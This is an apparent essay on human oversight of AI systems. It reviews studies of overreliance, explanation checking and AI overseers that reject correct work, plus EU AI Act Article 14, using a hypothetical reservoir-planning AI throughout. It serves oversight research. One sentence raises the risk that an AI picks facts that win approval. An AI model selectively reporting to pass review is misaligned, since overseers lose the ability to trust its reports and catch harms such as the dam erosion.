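At the reservoir, an engineer might ask why the AI plans to hold the water high from March to June instead of lowering it in April. A faithful one-line answer is that lowering it would leave less water for the summer. This answer omits the erosion of the foundation because the erosion played no part in the AI's choice. To catch the mistake, she would have to ask how the results of the two plans would differ. That answer takes two lines, one about the summer's water and one about the foundation.

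Her choice of comparison plan also matters. If the other plan also keeps the reservoir nearly full, both plans wear away the dam and the erosion won't appear in the answer. The engineers' usual practice would be a poor comparison because they too would keep the water high before summer.

### The cost of checking

Two other computer scientists, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, have argued that an explanation improves a decision only so far as it helps people verify the AI's answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat verifying as a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and accepting the AI's answer takes no effort. In a simplified form, checking is worthwhile if

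c < p · q · L

where c is the cost of checking, p is the chance that the AI is wrong, q is the chance that checking exposes the mistake, and L is what the mistake would cost.

Suppose one reservoir plan in twenty has a serious fault, and each fault that gets through takes 200 hours to repair. Catching every fault would save an average of 0.05 × 200 = 10 hours per plan. Working out a plan from scratch takes 12 hours, so without an explanation the engineers do best to accept whatever the AI proposes. An explanation that exposes nine faults in ten saves an average of 9 hours of repairs per plan, so it is worth checking if that takes 2 hours but not if it takes 11, even though 11 hours is quicker than starting from scratch. An explanation that takes 2 hours to check but exposes only one fault in ten saves an average of 1 hour, so it isn't worth checking either.

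On this account, overreliance can be a sensible response to an unhelpful explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. In one experiment, people guessed the calories in a photo of a meal, and the AI's explanation listed ingredients whose calories they would also have had to guess.

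In five studies, 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to overreliance on the AI in easy mazes but reduced it in harder ones. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. People also overrelied less when a right answer earned them more money.

This is good evidence that overreliance isn't inevitable, but mazes are unusually easy to check. Anyone can follow a proposed route and see whether it reaches the exit, so q is close to 1. If the engineers follow the spring plan step by step, they find that the reservoir fills and no flood occurs, so the check is easy but exposes nothing. They wouldn't know that q was so low, and would believe they had checked the plan.

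### Seeing inside the model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices using predictions from a simple formula. Everyone got the same predictions, but only some people saw the formula. The shorter version of the formula added $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was far too high.

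People who saw the short formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But in the first two experiments, people who saw a formula corrected the bathroom mistake less than people who saw only the prediction. In the third, everyone wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among people who got a message pointing out the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the details of the formula probably distracted people from how unusual the apartment was.

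These results complicate the case for judging an explanation by how well its readers can predict the system. An engineer could predict exactly how the AI will set the gates and still not notice that the setting is wrong. On the other hand, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the odd apartments after seeing in the formula how much it added for a bathroom. They had time and were looking for a fault, whereas the participants were trying to price an apartment.

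In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well, so that nobody could excel just by copying the AI. About 100 people in each group judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school entrance exam. On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people working alone 82%. People who also saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Those who were also shown highlights of the words that most influenced the AI reached 88%, not a significant change.

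That average combined two opposite effects: the explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they agreed with it more in both cases. Better explanations didn't solve the problem. For the reviews, people did no better with highlights chosen by a person than with the AI's own.

Bansal and colleagues also tried a rule under which the display highlighted evidence for the opposite answer as well whenever the AI's confidence was below its median. People then agreed less with the AI when it was unsure, but their final accuracy didn't significantly improve. Of the AI's eight mistakes on each set of 50 reviews, seven fell in the less confident half. The eighth came with high confidence and a one-sided explanation, which makes a mistake hard to find. In the reservoir example, the AI could be fully and correctly confident that its plan will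 fill the reservoir and prevent floods, so this rule would never trigger a warning about the foundation.

These experiments used simple models, and most of the explanations were formulas or highlighted words. Today's models write fluent arguments, which may be more persuasive. Hong and Roth's small study of GPT-4's explanations suggests they are, because people's confidence rose much more than their accuracy.

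### Reading too much into an explanation

People can understand everything in an explanation and still infer things it doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no machine learning training about an AI that scored applications for a higher credit limit. One explanation was a set of curves, each showing how an applicant's score would change if one fact about them changed and the rest stayed the same. The curves don't show how much each fact contributed to the current score, but all nine tried to work this out from them, for example by assuming that the steepest curve belonged to the most important fact.

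Giving people more information often failed to correct their mistakes. When they saw three kinds of explanation side by side, they tended to stick with a favourite and treat any agreement with the other explanations as confirmation. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably help either, because it never pointed out what was wrong with the inference they had already made.

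Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that does point this out and tested it with 316 people. Each person studied either the curves or a list of scores showing how much each fact had contributed, then answered ten questions without the chatbot. The right answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people recognised those six.

| Help during the study phase | With contribution scores | With curves |
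| --- | --- | --- |
| A brief note on what the explanation shows | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| A chatbot that says what the explanation can't show | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| A chatbot that also supplies an explanation that answers the question | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People using the full chatbot had learned to tell the questions the explanation could answer from those it couldn't. Answering "cannot tell" more often would have been enough to improve their results on the second kind, but they also did better on the first (80.4%, against 67.6% with contribution scores). The chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study, and some of their advantage may come from the extra practice. Extra time can't explain the gap between the two chatbots, because their users took about equally long.

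The engineers at the reservoir could read a true explanation that the AI keeps X below 9 because floods follow higher values. They might easily take this to mean that any value below 9 is safe. One more sentence, stating that the explanation covers floods but not the foundation, would take seconds to read and would suggest the question they need to ask.

Whoever writes that sentence has to foresee the mistake. Xuan and colleagues advise against listing every limit at the start, because readers would have to work out which ones matter. Their chatbot waits for a question and then explains the relevant limit. In the trial, people had to ask it at least five questions about each applicant, but an engineer who thinks she already knows what the explanation means has no reason to ask any.

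### AI overseers that reject correct work

An organisation short of human attention can have a second AI check the first. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five language models in this role. Each model was given a request, such as one for a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. It was also given customer reviews and another AI's recommendation, which either met every requirement or broke one. When a requirement was broken, the customer reviews always included one that showed it.

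Chen and colleagues varied the trace, an account of the steps that the first AI had supposedly taken. They also varied whether each review carried the name of the restaurant it described. They analysed 4,551 judgments in all, and about half came from the version without the names. That half showed this pattern:

| Trace | Bad recommendations rejected | Good recommendations rejected | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
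| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed walkthrough | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Walkthrough plus a claim to have double-checked | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates an overseer's skill from her readiness to reject. If H is the share of bad recommendations she rejects and F the share of good ones, then

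d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A higher d′ means that she distinguishes good from bad more reliably, and a lower c means that she rejects more readily. Longer traces changed d′ little and lowered c a good deal. (With H so close to 100%, both figures depend on a statistical correction, so the plain percentages are the safer guide.)

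Compared with no trace, the most elaborate trace raised one open model's rejection rate for good recommendations from 58% to 96%, while the rates for two versions of Claude Opus rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Naming the restaurant on each review lowered the 96% rate to 65%. Without names, about 60% of the mistaken rejections included the objection that it was unclear which restaurant a review was about, and that objection disappeared when names were added. But the three open models still rejected more good recommendations as the traces got longer, sometimes because no review confirmed that a requirement was met.

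Whether this matters depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Chen and colleagues calculate that among 1,000 recommendations, half of them bad, a detailed trace prevents 7 missed errors and adds 105 false alarms. The trace is therefore worthwhile only if a missed error does at least fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. A missed error that caused a dam to fail would easily meet that condition. But the engineers would have to investigate every plan the second AI rejected, and if most turned out to be fine, they might stop taking its rejections seriously.

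Chen and colleagues used models instead of people as overseers, so their results are only partial evidence about people. A model doesn't get bored or skip to the end of a long trace, while the people in the apartment experiments seem to have gone wrong because the details took up their attention. Explanations also made these models reject more good advice, whereas they made Bansal and colleagues' participants accept more bad advice. The study also didn't test mistakes that the overseer can't see in the evidence, which is the engineers' problem with the erosion.

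### What European law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch it for faults, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stop the system safely. These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the first group includes recruitment and critical infrastructure, the second includes medical devices and lifts, and the dates are fixed whether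 or not the technical standards are ready.

Article 14 covers most of the corrections an overseer might make to a single decision, but it doesn't set a minimum time for checking or a share of faults the overseer must catch. It addresses overreliance by requiring that overseers be aware of the risk. In the apartment experiment, people did better after a message pointed out one odd apartment. A general reminder not to trust the model too much would have left them to find that apartment themselves.

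Overseers may also lack the information they need. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that a company that builds its product on another firm's model may not get the technical details, which makes meaningful oversight harder for its customers. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

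Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for borderline cases or the kinds of answer the AI was likely to misjudge. The workshops recorded people's experiences but not how many errors they caught, so they can't show which approach works best.

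### Who chooses what to leave out

If the reservoir AI makes 10,000 forecasts about a plan and an engineer has an eight-hour day to read them, she has less than three seconds for each. Any explanation she can use must leave out almost everything. Full coverage allows these omissions, but somebody has to pick out the facts that would change her decision.

The engineer hasn't seen them, and the AI may favour facts that win approval. But before the AI proposes anything, she and her colleagues can set a rule for what it must report. For each of their standing questions, the rule might require the AI to report the biggest difference between its plan and three alternatives the engineers have chosen, one of which empties much of the reservoir early. An auditor with the full set of forecasts could then check whether the AI had followed the rule, whereas nobody could show that it had broken a rule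 such as "report whatever matters".

The third apartment experiment suggests another rule for choosing what the AI reports. People who made their own estimates first did not miss more errors when they saw the formula than when they didn't. The engineers could first write down what they expect the plan to do to the dam, the town and the water supply, and the AI would then report only where its forecasts differ from theirs. They would expect the dam to be as strong in June as in March, so the erosion would be near the top of the list. Writing down their expectations takes some of the engineers' time, but it lets them spend the rest on things they are wrong about.

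Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding a model's details until the user asks for them, and training a second model to flag unusual cases. Flags help when the AI uses alien concepts, because they don't require a name for what is unusual. The second model could warn the engineers that one of the AI's internal quantities will stay in its middle range for longer than in any spring on record. They wouldn't know what that meant, but they would know which plan to examine. The second model has to be selective too, because among thousands of internal quantities a few will always set a record.

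All these rules can miss a harm that no standing question covers and that looks normal to the monitor. The engineers could catch some of these harms by picking one plan in twenty at random, after the AI has explained it, and giving a separate team several months to check everything the AI predicted. The result would come too late for that season's gates, but the foundation weakens only after many seasons. A team that found the erosion by autumn could add a question about it to the list before the next spring plan.
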